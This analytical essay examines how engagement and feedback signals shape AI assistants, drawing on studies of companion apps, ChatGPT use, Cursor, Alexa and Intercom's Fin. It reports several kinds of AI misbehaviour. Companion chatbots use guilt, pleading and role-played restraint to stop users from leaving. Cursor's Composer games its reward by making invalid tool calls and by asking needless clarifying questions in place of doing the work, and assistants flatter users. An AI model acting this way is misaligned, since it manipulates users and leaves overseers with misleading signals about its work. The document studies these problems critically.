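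In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with 804 people, replies that took the user's side affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. Whether the replies were friendly and human in tone or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to either. A company can therefore keep its assistant's kind manner, which may help someone listen to unwelcome advice, and still have it say that the other person has a point. Making a flattering assistant sound colder wouldn't be enough to fix it.

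Complaints are more reliable than praise. Users gain nothing from a false thumbs-down, and they usually give a thumbs-down because the answer was wrong, missed the point or didn't work. Chai's star ratings were also better at weeding out bad replies than at finding excellent ones. The main exception appears in the simulated bookings, where users mark down an honest assistant because the news is bad. Even then, the booking did fail, and the company should fix the booking system instead of training the assistant to avoid the subject.

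This advantage may shrink as assistants improve. The share of rated Claude conversations with potential for disempowerment rose during 2025, and one explanation Anthropic offers is that users had fewer basic failures to report. If so, a thumbs-down in 2024 was more likely to be about a plain mistake than one given today, and a growing share of ratings comes from personal conversations, where it is hardest to tell whether a pleased user is better off.

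## Longer use, emotional attachment and dependence

A user can rate a reply seconds after reading it, but loneliness and dependence develop over weeks or months. The effect of a chatbot that people keep coming back to depends on how it holds their attention and on what they would otherwise have done with the time. The pressure to keep using it is easiest to observe when a user tries to leave.

### Replies to a goodbye

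De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye to the chatbot in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in three collections, and more often in longer chats. To see how popular companion apps respond, they had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic.

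Five of the six apps produced such replies, at an average rate of 37.4%. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none.

The team then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 Americans talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

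| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
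| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Carries on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined tactics.

The hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", produced the paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement. The baseline was almost zero, and people who got the hint sent about three extra messages and stayed 82 seconds longer.

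People stayed out of curiosity or to object, and enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving. When the team repeated the test of the hint with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

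Pleading and role-played restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app. The hint did not, although readers recognised it as manipulative. A company that tracked both messages and intentions to leave would therefore see more messages and no increase in intentions to leave. OpenAI removed a similar device, the teaser, from ChatGPT's replies in March 2026. But participants in these experiments saw the hint only once, and someone who sees it every night may tire of it.

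### Where the tactics might come from

The audit recorded only what the chatbots wrote, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning.

Training on engagement could certainly produce them. Chai's 2023 labels counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. The hint would often meet that criterion, but an ordinary farewell usually would not. Training on a different signal can have the opposite effect. Meta's assistant, for example, learned to say goodbye from training on heart reactions.

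But Chai, whose training for engagement is the best documented of the six, had the lowest rate among the five apps that used the tactics. The characters may matter more than the training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover will object to a goodbye whatever signal the company trains on. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare a model's replies as the same character before and after engagement training.

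### A month with ChatGPT

An extra minute after a goodbye does little harm by itself. To learn what happens over longer periods, OpenAI and MIT researchers studied existing ChatGPT users and ran a trial, both reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025).

In November 2024, 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode answered a short survey. Of these, 1,743 were power users, meaning they had ranked among the top thousand senders of voice messages on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views.

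The team also ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as affection, pet names or requests for emotional support. Among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. A small number triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations, but these users would barely affect an average across all users.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Every condition paired one of three ways of talking with one of three kinds of topic.

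| | Options |
|---|---|
| Way of talking | Text, a neutral voice, or a voice with a more engaging personality |
| Topic | Personal prompts, practical prompts, or anything the user liked |
| Outcomes | Loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence, problematic use |

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial's assigned conditions had no significant effects, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

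After adjusting for time spent, Phang and colleagues found that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text. That adjustment weakens the protection random assignment gives against differences between the groups. If an engaging voice leads lonely people to talk for longer, then voice and text users who spent the same amount of time are different kinds of people.

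Across all conditions, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but spent less time socialising. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. The time of year could have produced the same changes.

Time spent with ChatGPT had a modest negative correlation (−0.22) with the change in people's social contact, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that change. Among the heaviest users, social contact fell significantly, and dependence and problematic use rose significantly.

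### Why heavy use doesn't settle the cause

The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. If a man's closest friend moved abroad in the second week, he might see fewer people and spend an hour every evening with ChatGPT. The trial would record heavy use and a loss of social contact, even if the chatbot caused none of that loss and made his evenings easier.

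The tendency of isolated people to use chatbots more does not fully explain why heavy users lost some social contact. People with less contact at the start did use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), but they also tended to gain contact over the month (a correlation of −0.07 between starting level and change). Part of that gain is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to be closer to average the next time. If starting levels were the only cause, heavy users should have gained a little contact.

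That leaves events during the month, such as the friend's departure, and the effect of the chatbot. Each can also add to the other. The man might turn to ChatGPT because his friend has left, and then skip the evening class where he would have met somebody new.

A trial could separate these explanations by randomly varying the amount of use, for example by offering a daily limit to half of a group of heavy users. Some trials have instead compared using a companion with doing something else. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or do a comparison activity. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the comparison group played word games, both groups continued daily for 21 days, and four weeks later the games had proved more habit-forming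 than the companion. Daily use of a companion evidently doesn't become a habit for everyone, but people who agree to join such a study may differ from those who seek out a companion because they are lonely.

#### A year on Character.AI

In a much longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 had stopped using chatbots.

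Heavy chatbot use at the start had no direct link to well-being a year later, once the analysis accounted for earlier well-being and later use. People who were still using the chatbots heavily at the end had lower well-being, as did those who confided in them more. They also spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that companions displace human contact and that the lost contact mainly explains the lower well-being.

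Lost in-person contact plays a smaller role in their own figures. In the model for intensity of use, use one standard deviation higher was associated with well-being about 0.08 standard deviations lower. Reduced in-person contact accounted for only about a quarter of that difference (0.02). The remaining 0.06 was a direct association between use and well-being, which was not statistically significant.

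The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the follow-up survey measured use, in-person contact and well-being at the same time. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year may have turned to the chatbot afterwards. 63% of the original participants did not return, and heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they still had less information about heavier users, who matter most to the question.

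### Relief from loneliness

People often turn to companions because they are lonely, and there is experimental evidence that the conversations help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas also co-wrote, tested for a causal effect because earlier studies were mostly interviews with people who already used such apps. People who dislike a companion soon stop using it, so interviewing those who remain makes the apps look better than they are.

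In part of this research, participants talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers found that companions eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than activities like watching YouTube videos. In another study, covered by the 2026 review, a human peer helped more than a supportive chatbot did.

These results don't contradict the findings about heavy use. A chat can make somebody feel less lonely that evening without giving them anyone to call when they are ill. It could even leave them more isolated, by easing the discomfort that would have pushed them to go out and meet people. But for someone who is housebound or recently bereaved, relief on most evenings may be a benefit even if nothing else in their life changes.

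Whether a companion seems to help also depends on what it is compared with. A company can compare it with an evening of videos, while a critic can compare it with dinner with a friend. Either comparison can be appropriate, depending on the user's circumstances.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

The strongest evidence on what the chatbot itself contributes comes from changing only its behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1, an open model, in a trial with 2,028 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

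They found a direction in the model's internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by expressing emotion, joking, sharing personal details and showing interest in the user. They then shifted the model along it:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text at some point inside the model, v is the relationship-seeking direction, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally, at +1 it is very warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers made five versions of the model, randomly assigned each participant to one, and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or political questions.

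| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions, compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after the month | No difference (within 0.05 standard deviations either way) |
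| Social health after the month | No clear difference |

Participants gradually came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Meanwhile, their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, more steeply with the warm versions. Most of that growth came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the model, although it took extra time.

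Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may still want cigarettes after he stops enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting were rising or falling, and measured wanting by how sad participants felt at the end of conversations. They found that 23% wanted the model more while liking it less, which they call a sign of dependency.

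The 23% is less alarming than it sounds. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. Feeling a little sadder when a conversation ends is also much less serious than an addiction that makes someone lose a job.

The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person in every 23 showed the pattern when given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people had both a relationship-seeking model and personal conversations, as they would with a companion product, the figure was one more in every 11.

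After four weeks, people who used a warm model had about the same emotional and social health as people who used a cold one, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a large average effect in either direction. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. The researchers suggest that personal conversations with the model may take time away from more useful activities rather than cause harm directly. Four weeks may be too short for harm to develop, and an average can hide harm to a few vulnerable people.

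#### What a release test would have shown

People tire of warmth, so a short test overstates how much they will like it. In a one-week test of five sessions, people would have rated the warm versions about 10 points more engaging on average, but by the end of the month the difference was only 4 points. A company that collected ratings after a month would be less tempted to choose the warmest model.

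A longer test would help much less if the company counted return visits. The warm versions left people wanting more AI companionship, so they might also have brought more people back. The trial couldn't confirm this because the researchers scheduled the sessions.

Attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and fell at the highest. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models for relationship-seeking behaviour and put the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.3. A company that tuned its assistant's warmth to maximise attachment would therefore make it somewhat warmer than the typical model but stop well short of the highest level, where users start to find it off-putting, so the assistant would not look extreme to a reviewer.

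#### Choosing a chatbot next time

Talking to an AI can also change whom people want to talk to next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

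Most of that gap came from the people who had talked to a person. The group sizes imply that about 68% of those assigned to the AI had already wanted an AI, so their overall preference hardly changed. Among those assigned to a person, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Many had expected a stranger to judge them and found that the stranger didn't. The experiment may show people coming to prefer AI, but it also shows that talking to a stranger for five minutes can reduce that preference.

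Shi and colleagues also analysed preferences in the 28-day ChatGPT trial. Daily use shifted people's preferences for personal matters away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Because the trial randomly assigned some participants to receive personal prompts, this is better evidence than the heavy users' results that a chatbot can change what people want. It doesn't show that the change is bad for them. Someone who gets useful advice from an AI on a family quarrel has a good reason to ask it again, but a company that only counts return visits can't distinguish that person from one who has stopped confiding in a sister.

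### How many users are affected

Severe cases are too rare for trials of this size to study, so estimates of how common they are come from companies' own records. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for ChatGPT's users in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people, if 800 million use ChatGPT weekly |
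|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, having outside clinicians review the descriptions, and measuring how often conversations matched them. The attachment category covers signs that a user may be attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. It might include users who protested GPT-4o's retirement by describing it as a lost partner, but it should not include people who simply enjoy chatting.

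Rare conditions are hard to count because even a very good detector makes mistakes. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.03% of everyone else would flag 0.07% of users, and more than two in five of those would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says that later figures may not be comparable as its methods change. Its estimate could also be too low, since some people in a crisis never mention it to ChatGPT. Even clinicians who rated the model's replies in such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

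The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some people would develop psychosis or mania each week even if chatbots didn't exist, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT, as much of the public does. People can also use AI for company without being unhealthily attached to it. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of UK adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

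The company could learn more about the cause by comparing these rates between versions in an A/B test. Suppose a new version raises the share of users with signs of heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.18%. With 100,000 people in each group, the company would expect about 150 cases with the old version and 180 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million in each group, it would expect about 1,500 and 1,800, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. ChatGPT has enough users for a test of that size, and the detector's mistakes would matter less because they would affect both groups.

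## Task-bounded conversations compared with open feeds

Many conversations with an assistant are task-bounded, meaning that the user has a goal they can reach, such as getting a refund, a working formula or a recipe for tonight. Users have a reason to leave once they reach that goal, so there is little time for attachment to grow. An open feed, such as a stream of posts or short videos, has no natural end and keeps supplying items that people are likely to react to. The same signal can mean different things in the two settings.

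### What an end point changes

People with a task usually know what they want before the assistant replies, so it is harder to win their approval by changing what they want. Somebody can often check the result outside the conversation, for example by looking at a bank account. Once the user has the result, more conversation mostly takes up their time.

Suppose two people each receive a cracked kettle and ask a conversational assistant for a $40 refund. The first gives an order number, confirms the card and thanks the assistant, and the money arrives the next day. The second gives her order number twice, reads about a warranty she never mentioned and sends a photograph. The assistant finally tells her that the refund is on its way, but never issues it. She leaves after 14 messages. Four hours later she still has no confirmation email, so she opens a new chat.

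| Reward | Refund settled in 3 turns | Refund that fails after 14 turns |
|---|---|---|
| One point per turn | 3 | 14 |
| One point for each reply that draws at least two more messages | 1 | 12 |
| One point for a new session within six hours | 0 | 1 |
| One point if the customer leaves the chat and doesn't reopen it | 1 | 1 |
| One point if the money arrives | 1 | 0 |

The first three rewards favour the failure. The second is the label Chai used for its companion characters in 2023, and the third resembles the quick return Meta's offline predictor estimates. A return within hours often means the first answer didn't work. A company can make this signal more useful by checking whether the new session is about the same subject, since another chat about the kettle, unlike a question about teapots, is a bad sign.

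The average number of turns per chat hides the problem. If 90% of refund chats go like the first and 10% like the second, the average is 4.1 turns. A new version that fails twice as often would raise the average to 5.2 turns, which would look like a 27% gain in engagement.

Rewarding short conversations would invite a different kind of gaming, because the quickest way to end a chat is to send the customer to a helpline. Long conversations can also be productive. In June 2026 figures from Cursor, an AI code editor, longer conversations with its coding agents were more likely to produce a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase). Developers merged a smaller share of these pull requests, 59% compared with 67%, but the additional pull requests more than made up for the difference.

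### Alexa's rephrased requests

A request for a song is a clearly bounded conversation. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon used such requests to correct the mistakes of Alexa, its voice assistant, without paying people to label data. When Alexa transcribed a request as "play maj and dragons" and found no such band, some users gave up, while others tried again with "play imagine dragons". The system learned the correction from the users who tried again and applied it for everyone.

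The Alexa study used three months of logs from millions of customers and grouped each person's requests into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between one request and the next. A session failed if the user cut Alexa off, for example by saying "stop", or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle a request. Every other session counted as a success, so someone who heard the wrong song and let it play was counted as satisfied.

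The system then looked for a rephrased request t that did better than the original request s. In the simplest case, it replaced s with t if

P(user moves from s to t) × P(t succeeds) > P(s succeeds)

Suppose 100 people make the garbled request and none gets the music. Forty of them rephrase it, and 36 succeed. The left side is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the right side is zero, so Alexa starts making the correction itself. If the original request had satisfied 40 people right away, the right side would have been 0.4 and the system would have left the request alone, even though the rephrased version worked 90% of the time. The rule is cautious because it requires many users to have made the same correction.

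In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, the corrections cut the rate of failed requests by over 30%. Three months after the launch, about 12 corrections clearly helped for every one that made things worse.

The bad corrections show that a behavioural signal can mislead even when the task is simple. The system learned to answer a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" with "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request may have failed for a while, so people settled for something similar. The system then treated the substitute as what they had meant. The team blocked corrections that did worse than the original requests.

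*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a subtler problem that appeared as the system kept learning from its own results. If Alexa learns to turn the misheard "play theme" into "play team by lorde", users get the right song and stop rephrasing, so "play theme" looks like a successful request in the logs. The system then drops the correction, the failures return, and it learns the same correction again. Counting every correction as the user's own step causes the opposite error. If Alexa wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the resulting failure counts against a request that had worked.

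The newer version records its own corrections separately. It gives them more weight when they do better than the original request, and less when the user follows with something that sounds similar. This reduced defects by up to 31% relative to the older method. Any company that trains repeatedly on user signals faces a similar problem, because a successful fix removes the complaints that showed why it was needed.

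### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers give a clear signal when an editor suggests code, because they either accept the suggestion or don't. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor used these decisions to train its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

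0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion when p is above 25% and nothing otherwise. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the model had the same number of opportunities as before, programmers accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and were interrupted about a fifth less often. Training on an engagement target could hardly have produced that result, because every suggestion not shown would have counted as a loss.

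A model can still raise its acceptance rate without being more useful, by suggesting only obvious code such as a closing bracket. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, GitHub first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company then began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept as well. An early version of its reinforcement learning padded the code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

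#### An agent that asked too many questions

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours, each trained on users' responses to the one before. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%, and replies came 10.3% faster. The faster replies may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

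Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. The team had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so these attempts carried no penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions, which looked polite. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and a question contains no edit to penalize. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking is better. The same is true of any task where the model has less than an even chance of success, even if the request is clear. Composer asked more questions and made fewer edits until the team noticed the trend and changed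 the reward.

Giving zero reward for holding back worked well in Tab, where making no suggestion is often right, but it let Composer avoid work by asking questions. Meta's assistant, by contrast, asked about half as many questions after training on heart reactions. Neither reward measured whether a particular question helped.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users who are trying to finish something. This is true of a broken tool call, which a programmer sees at once, but less so of a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

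Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a slower measure that Cursor calls Keep Rate, the share of an agent's changes still in the code after fixed periods. Cursor also uses a language model to read users' replies. Moving on to the next feature suggests that the last one worked, while pasting an error report suggests that it didn't. Keep Rate is harder to game than a click, but code can survive because nobody has looked at it, like the shop employee's formula that left out December.

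### When silence counts as a solution

A natural measure of success in customer service is whether the customer's problem went away. Most companies can't observe this directly, so they count conversations that end without further complaint. Intercom, which sells businesses an AI agent called Fin to answer their customers, charges by this count.

Fin charges $0.99 per outcome. Its pricing rules distinguish a confirmed resolution, in which the customer says the answer helped, from an assumed one, in which the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for more help. The conversation counts as resolved after 24 hours of silence.

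| What the customer does after Fin's last message | Charge to the business |
|---|---|
| Writes "That helped" | $0.99 |
| Leaves satisfied without a word | $0.99 |
| Leaves frustrated without a word | $0.99 |
| Asks for a person | None |
| Returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the charge |
| Ignores a clarifying question and leaves | None |

Several of these rules protect the business that pays. Fin also hands customers to a person free of charge when it detects that they are frustrated. But under the rule in the last row, Intercom earns $0.99 if a customer leaves after a wrong guess and nothing if they leave after a sensible question, which gives it a reason to prefer guesses. Composer's incentive is the reverse. According to Fin's product page, its newest model asks for clarification instead of guessing, so Intercom at least recognises the danger.

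Misreading a single reply can also affect what Intercom charges. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) describes a small classifier that sorts customers' replies into positive, negative or no feedback. The classifier found 91% of the negative replies that a larger language model had identified. When it misses a complaint, Fin, Intercom's customer service assistant, may stop helping, and Intercom may charge for a problem that wasn't solved. Fin keeps working on a solved problem if the classifier mistakes praise for a complaint. Intercom considers confirmed resolutions more valuable because they are based on a clear reply.

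VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that Intercom also built its reinforcement learning around real resolution outcomes, and that Fin resolves two million queries a week. If Intercom charged for each one separately, wrongly counting 1% of them as resolved would bring in almost $20,000 a week. If the training rewards assumed resolutions, it also rewards any answer after which people stop replying, including one that convinces them to give up.

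The published gains are therefore hard to interpret. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% with the new model. More people may have got an answer, or more may have left without saying whether they had. The company's later claim of 8.6% more confirmed resolutions for Apex 2.0 is better evidence because it excludes people who left without responding. However, it still includes people who were only being polite, like the simulated shoppers who thanked an agent for a failed attempt.

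Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* itself warns of a conflict of interest when a vendor's AI grades its own work and the grade determines the bill. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a post on Intercom's user forum, points out that Intercom cancels a charge only if the customer reopens the same conversation. The woman with the kettle started a new chat, so her first would still count as resolved, as it would if she had phoned instead.

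Nobody in the thread had measured how often this happens. One participant had audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a few false resolutions, mostly from customers who hadn't followed the instructions or disliked a correct answer. Another had seen Fin close conversations while customers were clearly struggling, and blamed a faulty set-up. These are anecdotes, and the person who asked the question was thinking of selling an auditing product.

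The most practical suggestion in the thread was for the business to compare each refund Fin promises with its payment records. A customer may leave happy because Fin says the money is coming, whether or not the payment went through. The comparison would have exposed the failed kettle refund without anyone having to guess what the customer's silence meant.

### Tasks whose results nobody records

A general assistant rarely has such records. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an AI for advice on buying something. Only 18 contained a later message about the same purchase. None of the users said they had bought anything or given up, so the outcome of all 67 remained unknown. One person rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away, but may have booked somewhere else later.

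Amazon's managers use a more specialised tool to rehearse difficult conversations with a simulated employee. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40,000 managers used the tool over six months, with a median session of 135 seconds, and that only 22% came back. Use rose to four times its average in the two weeks before performance reviews were due.

Those numbers would be very poor for a companion product, but they suit a coach, since a manager with one awkward conversation ahead may need only one rehearsal. They are also consistent with people trying the tool and abandoning it. Of the sessions in which managers began to practise, 36% reached the end of the conversation, and the manager asked for feedback in 23% of those, or only about 8% of all practice sessions. Wu and colleagues take the session length and return rate as signs of serious use, but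 neither figure measures whether the real conversation with the employee went any better.

### What open feeds have shown

Social media companies have optimised for engagement for much longer than chatbot companies have, and research on feeds shows what can go wrong when no task limits a visit. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that measures only how long people stay can end up serving their impulsive side instead of their reflective one.

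The user in the earlier example wants ten items, gains 0.5 from each and loses 1 for every unwanted item. The platform can lengthen the visit by making its content more gripping or more worthwhile.

| Content | Items the user wants | Unwanted items | Session length | Net gain to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More gripping | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| More worthwhile | 14 | 1 | 15 | 6 |

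Both changes produce the same 15-item session. If the platform then makes the gripping content slightly more gripping, the user stops visiting, as in the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes an account. Kleinberg and colleagues want platforms to find out which kinds of content act like potato chips and which like salad, and to rely less on engagement for the chip-like kinds. They don't conclude that platforms should ban everything tempting.

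*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) tested this gap between behaviour and preference by asking Twitter users what they thought of the tweets its engagement-based ranking chose for them and the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Ranking by their stated preferences instead reduced angry and hostile content, though it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

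In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) reviewed evidence with experts from industry and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, and that platforms can increase retention further by adding measures of quality and surveys about individual items. Changes in ranking seldom had effects on well-being large enough for an ordinary experiment to detect, so the evidence that asking users increases retention is stronger than the evidence that it makes them happier.

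Asking users what they think may help less with an assistant than with a feed. Twitter's users could say they disliked a hostile tweet even though it had held their attention. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed them, so a survey right after the conversation would have wrongly favored those replies.

### How tasks and feeds differ

| | Task-bounded conversation | Open feed |
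|---|---|---|
| End point | The user gets the result or gives up | None, because another item is always ready |
| Checking success | Often possible, from a payment or a working program | Difficult without asking the user |
| Who starts the exchange | The user, with a request | The platform supplies items once the user opens it |
| Length of exposure | Usually limited by the task, though coding can take hours | As long as the next item holds attention |
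| Personal disclosure | Whatever the task needs, sometimes in great detail | Mostly inferred from clicks and viewing time |
| Source of income | Subscriptions, employers or a fee per result | Mainly advertising |

Most of these differences favour task-bounded conversations, but the amount users disclose is an exception. A feed may infer from someone's viewing habits that they are worried about their health, whereas a person who asks an assistant to explain lab results tells it both the results and the worry. The assistant can therefore tailor its reassurance to that person much more closely than a feed can.

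How a company earns its income determines which of the two kettle conversations it prefers. Suppose each reply costs one cent to produce, and the company could earn either three cents from advertising beside each reply or a 99-cent fee for each solved case.

| How the company earns money | 3 turns, refund paid | 14 turns, no refund |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription already paid | −3 cents | −14 cents |
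| Advertising beside each reply | +6 cents | +28 cents |
| Fee if the refund arrives | +96 cents | −14 cents |
| Fee if the customer goes quiet | +96 cents | +85 cents |

The figures are invented and ignore customers who leave for good after a bad experience. Still, a fee that depends on the refund gives the company by far the strongest incentive to get the refund right, and basing the fee on the customer's silence instead removes most of that incentive. A subscription gives the company a reason to keep each day's conversations short, but the company also needs people to renew, and they can do so out of habit as readily as because the service is useful.

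### Whether a task is enough to protect users

If an assistant gives a programmer code that looks good but doesn't work, the programmer sees an error message on running it and rates the assistant lower. This is consistent with records of conversations with Claude, in which those about software seldom had the potential to disempower the user. A user who leaves after two minutes also has less time to become attached to the assistant.

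However, a clear task protects users only when they can check the result, and many tasks have no quick check. The café owner had a clear task, to find out whether her figures made sense. The assistant flattered her work rather than her character, and nothing contradicted it until she had signed the lease. Essays, business plans and job applications have the same problem. People who write them want a verdict and the assistant gives one, but the real verdict comes weeks later from somebody else, if at all.

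An assistant can also extend a task that is already finished. After fixing the shop owner's formula, it might offer a chart, then a forecast, then a letter to his accountant. He can ignore the offers, but if he can accept each one with a single tap, the conversation starts to resemble a feed with autoplay. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, his impulsive side is more likely to take the next step. The offer of a letter is useful if he later sends it, but a count of accepted offers won't show whether he did.

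Loss of skill is even harder to see in user signals. Suppose 20% of a coding model's suggestions are wrong. A careful programmer accepts all the good ones and rejects 90% of the bad ones, so the acceptance rate is 82%. After a year of relying on the model, the same programmer rejects only 30% of the bad ones, and the rate rises to 94%. The company records a 12-point improvement although the model hasn't changed, and training on the later decisions would reinforce more of its errors.

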